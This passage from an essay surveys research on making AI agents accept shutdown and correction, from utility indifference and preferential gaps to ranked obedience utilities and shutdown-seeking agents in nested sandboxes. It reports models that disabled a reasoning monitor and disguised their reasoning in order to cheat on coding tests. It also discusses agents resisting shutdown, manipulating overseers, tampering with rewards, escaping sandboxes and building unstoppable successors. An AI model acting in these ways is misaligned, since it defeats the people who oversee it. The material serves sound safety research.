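| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

The tile sends a signal only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the maximum possible. Most of the agents in the fourth row learned to disable the tile, which supports Hudson's argument against simply forbidding refusal.

In the second experiment, an agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes it collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with standard training rejected about 95% of updates, while agents with the transformed goal accepted about 98%. A large reward for accepting updates did almost as well, at 96%. But when there was less fruit, agents trained with that reward were less likely to pick the supervised fruit and be updated.

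The version of the paper dated August 2026 adds a test on three language models. Each had to write code for tests that it could pass only by exploiting flaws in them. The prompt warned that a monitor would read the model's reasoning and, if the model planned to cheat, shut it down before it could submit code. Models given the goal of passing the tests disabled the monitor 73% of the time when the prompt mentioned a way to do so. With the transformed version of that goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat on about 90% of tasks. This fits the design, which changes only how an agent responds to being stopped.

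The models in this test followed a description of the goal in a prompt. The result shows that they can understand and apply the goal, but training might not instil it reliably. Hudson proposes testing that next.

### Agents that the transformed agent creates

None of these experiments lets the agent create another agent. Without an extension, the transformation would do badly on the construction site, because the agent's reward ignores everything that happens after it accepts an update. Refusing an update would not affect the cranes either. If people would stop the cranes half the time, cranes with a stop function are worth 50 to the agent and cranes without one are worth 100.01. The agent would therefore give up as much as 50 units to leave the stop function out, while the utility-indifferent agent leaves it out to gain 0.01.

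Hudson's extension first gives the agent the power to refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and every agent those agents create, and calculates its reward as if it refuses for all of them. This raises the value of the stoppable cranes to 100, so only the 0.01 remains. The extension also penalises the agent for creating agents that lack the same property, and the penalty is larger than the difference in value between any two actions under the original goal. The agent then writes the stop function.

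Hudson proves that this works if the designers know which actions create such agents. For now, they might approximate the list of those actions with ones that train a neural network on a non-corrigible goal. Hudson considers this kind of list unworkable for protecting the button itself. Hudson doubts that anyone can define "creating an agent" completely, but hopes that a trained system would learn the category from examples. Learning it too broadly would be safer than learning it too narrowly, because the agent would then only avoid some useful actions.

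The list would also have to include changes that the agent makes to itself. Suppose a rewrite would make the agent slightly faster but remove its preference for accepting updates. The agent's reward rises with the extra speed and doesn't fall with the loss of the preference, so the agent makes the change unless the change is penalised. Hudson proves that the agent has no incentive to change its goal for the sake of the change, but in this case the agent does it to gain speed.

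In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson is open to dropping requirement 4 from the definition of corrigibility. Hudson thinks a general method for keeping agents to safe and reversible actions might prevent them from both starting a nuclear war and creating an unstoppable successor. Such a method would be welcome, but an unstoppable successor is a more specific problem than a war. An agent that hands its work to one has made its own stop button useless, even if it does nothing else wrong and shuts down as soon as someone asks.

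## 2024 to 2026: agents that do not compare a long run with a short one

Utility indifference keeps the values of stopping and continuing exactly equal through an adjustment to the agent's utility that changes with every action. That adjustment also cancels the safety term. Thornley, a philosopher, proposes an agent that doesn't rank long runs against short ones, so their values don't have to be kept equal. The idea grew out of three theorems published in 2024 about when agents try to control their shutdown buttons.

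### Three theorems about the button

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the odds of a press. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press, it tries to prevent one. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it tries to cause one. The proof assumes that the agent:

- ranks two prospects the same way whatever other options it has;
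- has transitive preferences, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C;
- thinks at least one step ahead;
- prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects;
- doesn't mind shifts of probability between prospects it values equally;
- doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

Thornley doubts that designers could reliably break the last condition by training the agent to dislike tampering. As with added penalties, the training might miss some methods, such as threatening people or building a decoy button. The agent's dislike might also be too weak to stop it from tampering for a very large gain.

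The second theorem shows why an agent will usually prefer one state of the button to the other. It applies to agents with complete preferences, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. The agent's preferences must also be transitive and not depend on what other options it has. If such an agent is indifferent between two prospects, the slightest improvement to either makes it prefer the improved one.

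To prove this, suppose the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and prefers X+, a slightly improved version of X, to X itself. By transitivity, it also prefers X+ to Y. By the same reasoning, it prefers Y to a slightly worsened version of X.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that finds between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. The 6 possible short runs and 6 possible long runs make 36 pairs. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent is indifferent in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

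The third theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to control the shutdown button. The theorem again assumes complete and transitive preferences that don't depend on other options. The agent must also care only about how well it does at each step and when the button is pressed, and it must be patient enough to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it values finding 50 facts and then shutting down the same as finding 50, then none, and shutting down a step later. It will then give up all 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. A more patient agent is more useful, but it will also give up more to control the button.

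These theorems do not apply to Armstrong's correction, because it makes the agent's ranking depend on its options, but the correction has the faults that Soares and colleagues found. Thornley instead looks for preferences that designers could train into an agent, and drops the assumption that those preferences are complete.

### Preferential gaps

An agent without complete preferences can have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives some improvement or worsening of one of the options. Take three runs:

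- a long run that makes 5 paperclips;
- a short run that makes 3;
- a short run that makes 4.

The agent picks at random between the long run and either short run, but between the two short runs it always takes the one with 4 paperclips over the one with 3. An agent that was indifferent between the long run and the 3-paperclip run would prefer the 4-paperclip run to the long run. No single scale of utility can describe this agent's choices, because the long run would have to equal both 3 and 4.

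Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a whole run of the agent, and its length is the time until the agent receives the shutdown signal. The agent can have almost any preferences between runs of the same length, but it has none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad either run is. Preference is defined only by behaviour here, so an agent prefers one run to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

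### How the agent comes to ignore the odds

Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between run lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because a capable agent never faces a choice between fixed lengths. Whatever it does, it assigns some probability to every possible length. If it assigned a length zero probability, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would bet everything it had against that length for no gain. Its choices are therefore between gambles that cover the same lengths with different odds.

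Thornley next gives a rule for such gambles, using the example of an ice-cream shop that gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. For a dollar, the server will bias the wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours should refuse, because the dollar would only change the odds between things the customer doesn't rank. An agent that follows this rule and doesn't rank different run lengths won't give anything up to change the odds between them. Thornley calls this neutrality. If one action is better than another for some run length and no worse for any, a neutral agent chooses the first.

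In a worked case, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| Action | Chance of a short run | Paperclips in a short run | Chance of a long run | Paperclips in a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each run length. It allows shutdown, because doing so gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 in a short run and 3 rather than 2 in a long run.

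Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the run is short, and investing is better if it is long. To settle such cases, designers must set how much a dollar in a short run is worth relative to a dollar in a long run. Thornley suggests training the agent to be indifferent between two even gambles, one that adds $1 to a short run and one that adds $1 to a long run.

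The agent then invests, which we can show by writing each option as a pair of values, the first for a short run and the second for a long run. Investing is (0, 3) and taking the dollar is (1, 1). By neutrality, the agent prefers investing to an even gamble worth (0, 2.8). Because a dollar counts the same in either run, it is indifferent between that gamble and one worth (1.4, 1.4). By neutrality again, it prefers (1.4, 1.4) to (1, 1), so by transitivity it prefers investing to taking the dollar.

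In general, the agent picks the action X with the highest value of

Σ u(X, l),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths l, and u(X, l) is the utility it expects from X if the run has length l. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Without those probabilities, the agent behaves as if nothing it does can affect when it will receive the signal, though its beliefs about the signal may be accurate. Designers can also make it act as if short runs were, say, half as likely as long ones, by counting $1 in a short run as 50 cents in a long one.

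### The rules that have to be added

Having no preference between run lengths isn't enough to make an agent allow shutdown. An agent could choose at random between a sure short run and a sure long run but still pick whichever gamble has more expected paperclips, and so resist shutdown. The rule about the ice-cream wheel excludes this. Thornley also needs a rule for choices among three or more options. The agent must never take an option if it prefers another available one, and it must pick at random among the rest. Otherwise, an agent that allows shutdown when it has two options might resist when it has three.

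Thornley expects capable agents to follow these rules without special effort by their designers. For example, an agent that bribes a barista to hand it one of two identical cups of coffee wastes its user's money, so training will discourage the bribe. This argument is convincing for coffee, because the user doesn't mind which cup arrives, but less so for run lengths. Users often want a useful agent to keep running, and ordinary training might reward it for making sure that it does.

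The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown uses resources the agent could have put toward its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always true but discusses exceptions. For example, an agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best site. Having several separate ways to shut the agent down would make it unlikely to block them all by accident.

A harder exception arises when surviving an attempt at resistance is evidence of power. Suppose the agent reasons that, if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is then worth 0 in a short run and 10 in a long one, while allowing shutdown is worth 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one. If both lengths count equally, the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent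 would make only a feeble attempt. That seems right for an agent choosing how hard to try, but less reassuring if a feeble attempt sometimes succeeds.

### Reckless choices and managed news

A neutral agent gives no weight to the chance that its own conduct will get it shut down. In another of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. On average, the user ends up with $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. The neutral agent steals because theft yields $1 more than honest work whether the run is short or long.

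Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but points out that the agent doesn't resist shutdown, so people can shut it down and retrain it to count theft as a loss, after which it works honestly. This is a good answer for mistakes that people can notice and reverse, but it doesn't help if a single reckless act does permanent damage.

The agent also manages the news, as it would under Arbital's fixed weights. Thornley describes an agent that will earn $2 and then, if a coin lands well, may earn $3 more. People will probably shut it down before it can earn the $3. The agent can build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands well. A larger share of the long runs would then include the extra $3, raising their average value from $2.50 to about $3.33. Short runs are worth $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot.

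If the robot costs $1, the value of short runs falls to $1 and that of long runs to about $2.33, so the agent doesn't build it. Thornley therefore wants such commitments to be expensive. Thornley adds that the agent won't pay extra to hide them, since hiding them only makes an early shutdown less likely. Like any agent that won't pay to change the odds of shutdown, it must also accept some bad bets about its own shutdown, as the sane-bets proof showed.

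### What the agent builds

Thornley accepts that a neutral agent might create others that resist shutdown, but argues mainly that copying itself would be easier. An agent that wants help can duplicate its own parameters, and the copies will be neutral too. To get a capable helper that isn't neutral, it would probably have to train one, and would then have to make that helper do what it wants. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

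This argument applies to an agent that needs equals, but it doesn't cover the crane software, which the agent would write from scratch. On the construction site, leaving out the stop function raises normal work by 0.01. If it does so whether the signal comes early or late, a neutral agent leaves the function out. If the agent's goal also counts what the cranes build after it has shut down, cranes that nobody can stop are worth even more to it in a short run, and it would give up normal work to have them. Neutrality gives the agent no reason to give up work for a successor that is neutral or can be stopped.

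Designers can give the agent a reason to write a stop function through its preferences between runs of the same length. Suppose normal work is worth 40 in a short run and 100 in a long one, and the agent has learned to count cranes that keep moving after the signal as a loss of 1,000,000. With a stop function, the values for the two lengths add up to 140. Without one, the total is about −999,900. The agent therefore writes the function no matter how unlikely an early signal is, as a causally indifferent agent would.

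Thornley claims that neutral agents have a related advantage over the agents of Armstrong and Holtman. He argues that those agents act as if nobody will shut them down, so they have no incentive to stay responsive to shutdown commands. This is too broad for Holtman's agent, which protects its shutdown goal from rewriting. The contrast with the 2015 agent holds, because a neutral agent's plans include short runs and what happens in them.

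The safety term can therefore influence what a neutral agent does before the signal, but only if training instilled the term correctly. Thornley's main argument was meant to work even for an agent whose only goal is making paperclips, and that agent has no reason to write stop functions. A neutral agent also won't use any resources to repair a corroded wire connecting it to the button, because the repair would only make an early signal more likely.

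### Training the pattern

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way of training this pattern. Their agents collect coins on small grids. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose between a short run and a long one. It plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

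λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the present run length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a number below 1, set to 0.9 in the grid experiments. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short run in all of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the reward for another short run is multiplied by 0.81, and the reward for a long run by about 1.23. The agent does best by varying its choice, and it has to vary it at random because it can't remember its earlier choices. Dividing by m removes the advantage a long run would have from offering more coins.

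The experimenters trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also trained a language model on 400 written descriptions of such choices, each with five possible answers. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. "Neutrality" measures how evenly it chooses between lengths. With two lengths, a score of 1 means an even split, and 0.75 means a split of about 79 to 21.

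| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The networks were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than ones trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept them from overfitting to the training grids. These are encouraging signs that designers can train the pattern and that it carries over to new cases. But the agents chose between run lengths that were certain. They didn't face gambles like allowing or resisting shutdown, where the argument depends on its added rules, and they couldn't build other agents.

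### Whether a capable agent would fill the gaps

Traders can exploit an agent with preferential gaps. Suppose it has a long run worth 5 paperclips, and someone offers a short run worth 3 in exchange. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then trade the short run for a long run worth 4, which it ranks below the one it started with. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. A capable agent might protect itself by forming preferences between long and short runs, and the second theorem would then apply to it.

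Thornley replies that an agent can avoid the trap by choosing resolutely, which means making a plan and sticking to it. For example, it can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. A capable agent's real options also all cover the same run lengths, so it wouldn't face trades between a sure long run and a sure short one. With the scales fixed, a neutral agent has complete preferences over the options it does face.

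That doesn't remove every danger. Thornley concedes that neutral agents break another standard condition, independence, which says that mixing two prospects with the same third one shouldn't reverse the agent's preference between them. In the robot example, the agent wants a robot that will resist shutdown for it before the coin toss, but wouldn't give anything up to resist after the toss. An agent that noticed this conflict might rewrite its preferences to resolve it.

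Thornley expects that rewriting its own preferences would be difficult for an agent, and that a neutral agent would do it in the way that takes the least effort, probably without hiding it. The agent could also do nearly as well as possible by rewriting itself to shut down at once unless it received the very best news. Thornley calls this "quite benign". It would be safe in most cases, but such an agent would do very little work. How hard it is for an agent to change its own preferences is an empirical question that the proofs don't answer.

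### Thorstad's restatement and the price of neutrality

In June 2026, Thorstad questioned both the theorems and the remedy. Thorstad's version of the problem replaces the button with a request to shut down, and covers only circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. In those circumstances, the agent should shut down when asked and not try to prevent the request. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad sets aside deception, the repair of safety measures and the control of later versions, so an agent could meet these requirements and still build successors that nobody can stop.

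Thorstad reads Thornley's first theorem as describing what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything, and compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to. As in the off-switch game, a request gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that respects people's wishes will also treat tampering with a button differently once someone has asked it to stop. On this reading, the theorem predicts resistance to requests only if the agent is badly mistaken about what people want or cares little about it.

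Like Thorstad's objection to the convergence argument, this objection has more force against predictions of catastrophe than against design work, because the shutdown button is meant for agents that would not stop when asked. An agent that wants only paperclips would learn from a request that people are about to stop it, but would have no reason to let them.

Thorstad also rejects a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Many of those functions favour avoiding shutdown in situations the agent hasn't met before. Thorstad objects that trained systems generalise. For example, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

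Critics say neutral agents reason like a tax-dodger who argues that they will be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail, and overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save the $10 and lose the windscreen. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

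The user may still lose out from the agent's neutrality, and this part of Thorstad's argument is stronger. Suppose a short run can collect 2 coins and a long run can collect 4. An ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets 4, while a neutral one gets 3 on average. If the long run offers 1,000 coins, the ordinary agent gets 1,000 and the neutral one averages 501. Cullen and colleagues define usefulness in a way that gives both agents the maximum score, and acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

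An agent that chooses each of two run lengths half the time can lose at most half of what was available, though the loss can be larger with more lengths. A neutral agent deployed in the world would lose less in many tasks, because it wouldn't choose its run length by chance and could still make long-term investments. It would lose most where its conduct determines how long people let it run, as when it chooses between honest work and theft.

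## 2024 to 2026: making obedience the first goal or the only one

A neutral agent still weighs its safety term against normal work, so a large enough gain in work can outweigh the term. The 2015 agent's compensation cancels the term. Several recent proposals are meant to prevent both problems. Some rank obedience above any amount of work, one makes openness to correction the agent's whole goal, and others have the agent aim for its own shutdown.

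### Ranking obedience above any amount of work

A lexical order works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. An agent with such an order compares its options by obedience first, and looks at normal work only to break ties. Suppose someone has told the agent on the construction site to stop:

| Plan | Obedience | Normal work | Place in the order |
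|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the half-built wall, then stop | 1 | 40 | First |
| Stop at once | 1 | 39 | Second |
| Ignore the order and put up a million buildings | 0 | 100,000,000 | Third |
| Ignore the order and finish one building | 0 | 100 | Fourth |

An agent that added a bonus of 1,000 for obedience to the value of its work would choose the million buildings.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, from December 2025, explains why no single ordinary number can express this rule if there is no limit on the number of tasks. Suppose each task is worth up to 10, and obeying a shutdown instruction earns a bonus of 15. The robot won't disobey to complete one task, but it will to complete two. A bonus of 1,000 fails at 101 tasks. An infinite bonus would work for any number of tasks, but an obedient robot would then score infinity whether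 its work was worth 2 or 9, so it couldn't tell good work from bad.

Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, add up to more than any other amount. The rule requires utilities without that property, so the paper uses pairs of numbers, one for obedience and one for work, and compares the work numbers only when the obedience numbers are equal.

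The first number must depend on what the person ordered. Stopping scores 1 if the order was to stop, and carrying on scores 1 if it wasn't, so the robot has no reason to block a shutdown or to cause one. A robot might not learn this from records of people's choices. If the records leave out the orders, it learns whatever most people preferred, and if most of them wanted a shutdown, it will cause shutdowns that nobody asked for. The paper therefore recommends building in the ranking and letting the robot learn only the value of tasks. It also assumes that people may be wrong about tasks but not about whether they want a shutdown.

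A strict ranking is easy to follow when the robot knows which actions obey the order, but it becomes impractical when actions only change the probability of obeying it. In the paper's example, a robot that put a rule against killing above everything else might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. The paper describes shutdown as more manageable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, just as they keep a qualified pilot on board an aircraft that has an autopilot.

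That is a fair point about the robot's own off switch, but it doesn't extend to the things the robot builds, because the shutdown variable in this model covers only the robot. Before anyone gives an order, building cranes with a stop function and building them without one both count as full obedience, so the robot chooses whichever gets more work done. It leaves the function out to gain 0.01. If designers extend the first number to the cranes, the robot will write the function however much work that sacrifices. But like any agent that puts stoppability before everything else, it will then keep inspecting forever or refuse to build.

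### Nayebi's five utilities

Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids endless checking by scoring the agent's next move instead of its long-run success at staying obedient. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the partially observable off-switch game, but also lets the agent send messages. Five utilities score what it does, in this order of priority:

| Utility | Score |
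|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for proposing and waiting, −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, lower if that chance changes |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every sentence in its messages is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | 0 if certain other measures stay as they would have been had the agent done nothing, down to −1 if they change |
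| Task | The value of the work, within fixed limits |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. Each score has a limit, so the sum behaves like a ranking if the gaps between the weights are large enough. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the impact score is always either 0 or −1. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then satisfy the paper's conditions. If the agent waits but also lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task, it scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. If it acts without asking and everything else goes perfectly, it scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so it always waits.

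For a single step, Nayebi proves that the best policy is to wait, tell the truth, keep impact to a minimum and only then do as well as possible at the task. This agent defers to anyone because its first utility rewards waiting itself, whereas the robot in the original off-switch game defers only if the person judges well enough. Deferring to a careless overseer can leave that overseer worse off. If an action is worth −2 and shutdown −1, an overseer who approves everything gets −2 from a perfectly corrigible agent. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

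The paper also proves that no single reward stream can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can tamper with its reward so that every later reward is higher than any it could earn honestly. In the proof, tampered rewards count the same as honestly earned ones of the same size. An agent that judged tampering by its present goal would not have that reason to tamper, so the theorem doesn't rule out every design with a single utility function.

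### Learning errors and longer tasks

A real system would have to learn the five scores, and it would plan imperfectly. Suppose its learned total is never wrong by more than m, and its policy falls short of the best one by at most c. The chance that it acts without approval, lies or has avoidable impact is then at most

C · (c + 4m),

where C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. With the weights above, C is 7/3. If m is 0.01 and c is 0.02, the chance is at most 14%.

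The guarantee for many steps is much weaker. Waiting now raises the agent's present score but may lower later ones, and the proof requires the present gain to exceed any later loss. This holds only if the agent cares very little about the future. With the weights above, each step must count for less than 1/41 as much as the one before. The paper puts the upper limit on this ratio at one third, by raising one weight at a time, but meeting all three conditions together requires a ratio below 1/11, whatever the weights.

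For more patient agents, the paper suggests clipping rewards, or capping their size. But a cap limits the present gain from waiting as well as the later loss, so the proof still fails for an agent that counts the next step at least half as much as the current one.

Errors also add up quickly. Suppose each step counts for 1/50 as much as the one before, and the errors are small enough to keep the chance of failure below about 0.1% for one step. The formula then allows a failure chance of about 5% over two steps and gives no guarantee over three. For longer tasks, the guarantee holds only for an agent that makes no errors.

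A reader of Nayebi's post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* objected to ranked goals in general, arguing that an agent that maximises expected scores in strict order would in practice attend only to the first goal, unless it could be certain about everything that affects that goal's score. Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities are tests of a single step, and that the agent can fully satisfy the first by waiting, which leaves it free to consider the others. The reader accepted this for the formal model but thought it would be hard to make a real AI suitably short-sighted about those four utilities.

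### What the five utilities cost

To defer to people, the agent has to ask before every action. On a construction site, someone would have to approve each movement of a crane, and the more work the agent could do, the more time people would spend answering its requests.

Ranking low impact above the task could stop the agent from working at all. If putting up a wall changes any of the measures in the fourth utility, the agent does better by proposing to do nothing. The 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggests narrow measures that a wall wouldn't affect, such as whether someone could still switch the agent off and whether its values are unchanged. It also suggests ignoring impact below a threshold. Either would let the agent work, but designers would again have to decide in advance which effects matter.

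The second utility penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, including an improvement. If a corroded wire leaves that chance at 90%, mending the wire scores −0.1 and leaving it alone scores 0, so the agent leaves it alone. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair such faults or report them. The third utility does not make the agent report the wire either, because staying silent is not lying.

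Requirement 4 comes up only in the multi-step version, where the agent can start a new agent. Nayebi defines this action so that the new agent inherits the same five utilities. The theorem therefore assumes that successors are corrigible and doesn't show that the agent would choose to make them so. It also doesn't cover crane software that the agent writes from scratch. The second utility gives the agent no reason to write a stop function for the cranes, because the agent's own switch works equally well whether or not they have one.

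The fourth utility could give the agent a reason to write the stop function. If the designers count "people can stop every machine on the site" among its measures, cranes without a stop function lower the fourth score, and no gain in the task can make up for that. The agent would then give up any amount of normal work to write the function. As with the earlier penalties, this depends on the designers thinking of the right measure.

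### No general test for a modified agent

Inheritance also fails if an intruder rewrites the agent. Nayebi proves that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the requirements. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does one forbidden thing if the program finishes and otherwise stays idle. A test that determined whether this agent ever misbehaves would also determine whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can do this for every program.

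The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular design is safe, or testing agents over a limited number of steps, which Nayebi recommends doing repeatedly. But the test in the proof samples runs, and an agent passes if its estimated chance of a violation is below a quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run in a hundred would usually pass, and so would one that misbehaves only after the test has ended.

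### Corrigibility as the only goal

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed dropping the normal goal and training an agent for corrigibility as a singular target. Harms defines a corrigible agent as one that robustly acts to give its principal, the person or people it answers to, the power to freely fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions, including the consequences of those actions.

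"Robustly" means that the agent keeps doing this even when damaged. In Harms's comparison, a robust manufacturer of spacecraft parts that has been sabotaged makes good parts more slowly or halts and reports the failure, but doesn't deliver defective parts. "Freely" rules out manipulation, because a principal whose choices the agent secretly controls isn't free to fix anything.

Harms uses variations on the plain switch to show why adding a stop mechanism to some other goal is not enough. If a spoken order replaces the button, the agent can no longer encase the button in concrete, but it has a reason to kill or paralyse anyone who might give the order. If the agent must instead stop whenever an imagined onlooker would have told it to, attacking people achieves nothing, but the agent still has a reason to manipulate what that onlooker would have said.

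An agent with no other final goal has less reason to discard this one. The 2015 agent leaves out stop functions because writing them takes time it could spend on U_N. Harms's agent has no U_N, so saving time on the building is worth nothing to it if its principal can no longer correct the result. Cranes that can't stop are a consequence of its actions that people can't fix, so it writes the stop function even if this delays the building a good deal. It also has reason to mend the corroded wire or tell someone about it. It doesn't need a list of what counts as a successor, since its goal covers whatever follows from its actions.

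The definition doesn't say how much effort the agent should spend looking for flaws, and it could always look for one more. But its principal can treat the excessive checking as a flaw and tell it to get on with the building, and an agent with this goal should accept that. This is an advantage over a strict ranking, where nobody can talk the agent out of another inspection. The drawback is that the agent doesn't value normal work for its own sake, so everything useful it does has to come from its concern for the principal's control. Harms thinks finding a simple, natural concept is more important than starting from a precise formula. This may be wise, but it means that no theorem shows how much work such an agent would do.

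Training would probably give an agent a goal slightly different from the intended one, and researchers disagree about what would happen then. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that a sufficiently corrigible agent would tend to become more corrigible, because it would help people find and correct its remaining faults. The argument that Soares and colleagues made against added penalties implies instead that an agent with a slightly wrong goal would hide the error and defend it.

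Which of these happens seems to depend on the error. An agent that is merely slow to report small faults would accept correction, since its goal favours being corrected. An agent that has learned to help people fix its actions and not its goal would admit its mistakes and repair its cranes, but it would resist a change to its goal, which is the only change that matters here. The hopeful view also assumes that people will keep looking for errors while the agent is still weak enough for them to correct.

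### Shutdown as the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. The proposal deliberately violates requirement 3. An agent that could reach its off switch would press it immediately and do no work, so its makers put barriers in the way and remove them when it completes tasks.

For example, the makers might put the button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes. An agent that can't crack them earns access to the button by working. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts down before it uses the skill on anything else, so the safe is also a tripwire for a dangerous ability. They could do the same for internet access by putting the shutdown instructions on a website.

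Goldstein and Robinson argue that giving an agent the goal of being shut down largely avoids endless checking. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be sure that it has succeeded, so it goes on counting them or making more. An agent that seeks shutdown can be certain that it hasn't succeeded while it is still running, and it can't check anything once it has shut down.

The agent might still try to overpower people before it attempts to shut itself down, if it expects them to respond to a failed attempt by preventing any more. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be less reliable for the agent than making a reasonable attempt to shut down, and that people who notice a takeover attempt can let the agent shut down.

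The agent might also manipulate people into stopping it, the danger that led Soares and colleagues to include requirement 3. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is not so serious, and giving in to the agent does at least remove its reason to continue. But if people always give in, causing alarm becomes an easy way to get shut down. The agent then has little reason to do the work, and it may have to do real harm before people take it seriously.

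### Conitzer's safety valve

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) answers the objection about manipulation more directly. The agent's main goal is to shut down, and its second is to do useful work. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak and the outer one is as strong as possible. The shutdown button lies between them, so an agent that escapes the inner sandbox can press it immediately.

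The inner sandbox is too strong if the agent can manipulate people but can't get out of it. Conitzer's remedy is to add an exit that requires less skill than manipulation. For example, a single visit to a certain public website could trigger the shutdown, because an agent that can talk people into something dangerous could more easily talk someone into visiting the site. Another exit could open when the agent solves puzzles about what other people think. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate people, but the easiest manipulation is harmless, provided the designers judge correctly which skills are harder.

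Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which nobody would ever create a dangerous AI:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, there is a weaker set that is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI whose abilities lie between the two before they build anything stronger.
- That AI leaves the sandbox at once and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

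Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong", and the last may be the hardest to rely on. Developers whose AI shuts down before finishing its job have a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Each time they do, the tripwire moves closer to the abilities it is supposed to detect.

The arrangement could also waste a lot of effort. If shutdown strictly outranks the task, the agent keeps trying to escape as long as it has any chance of succeeding, and never starts work. Conitzer expects that designers can set things up so that the agent soon does better by giving up. In another version, which Goldstein and Robinson also describe, the agent earns a shutdown by working. Suppose an hour spent trying to escape succeeds one time in a thousand, and ten hours of work guarantee a shutdown. Ten hours of escape attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time, so the agent works.

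An agent might serve well for so long that people come to depend on it, and then find a way out and stop. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves.

### What a shutdown-seeking agent leaves behind

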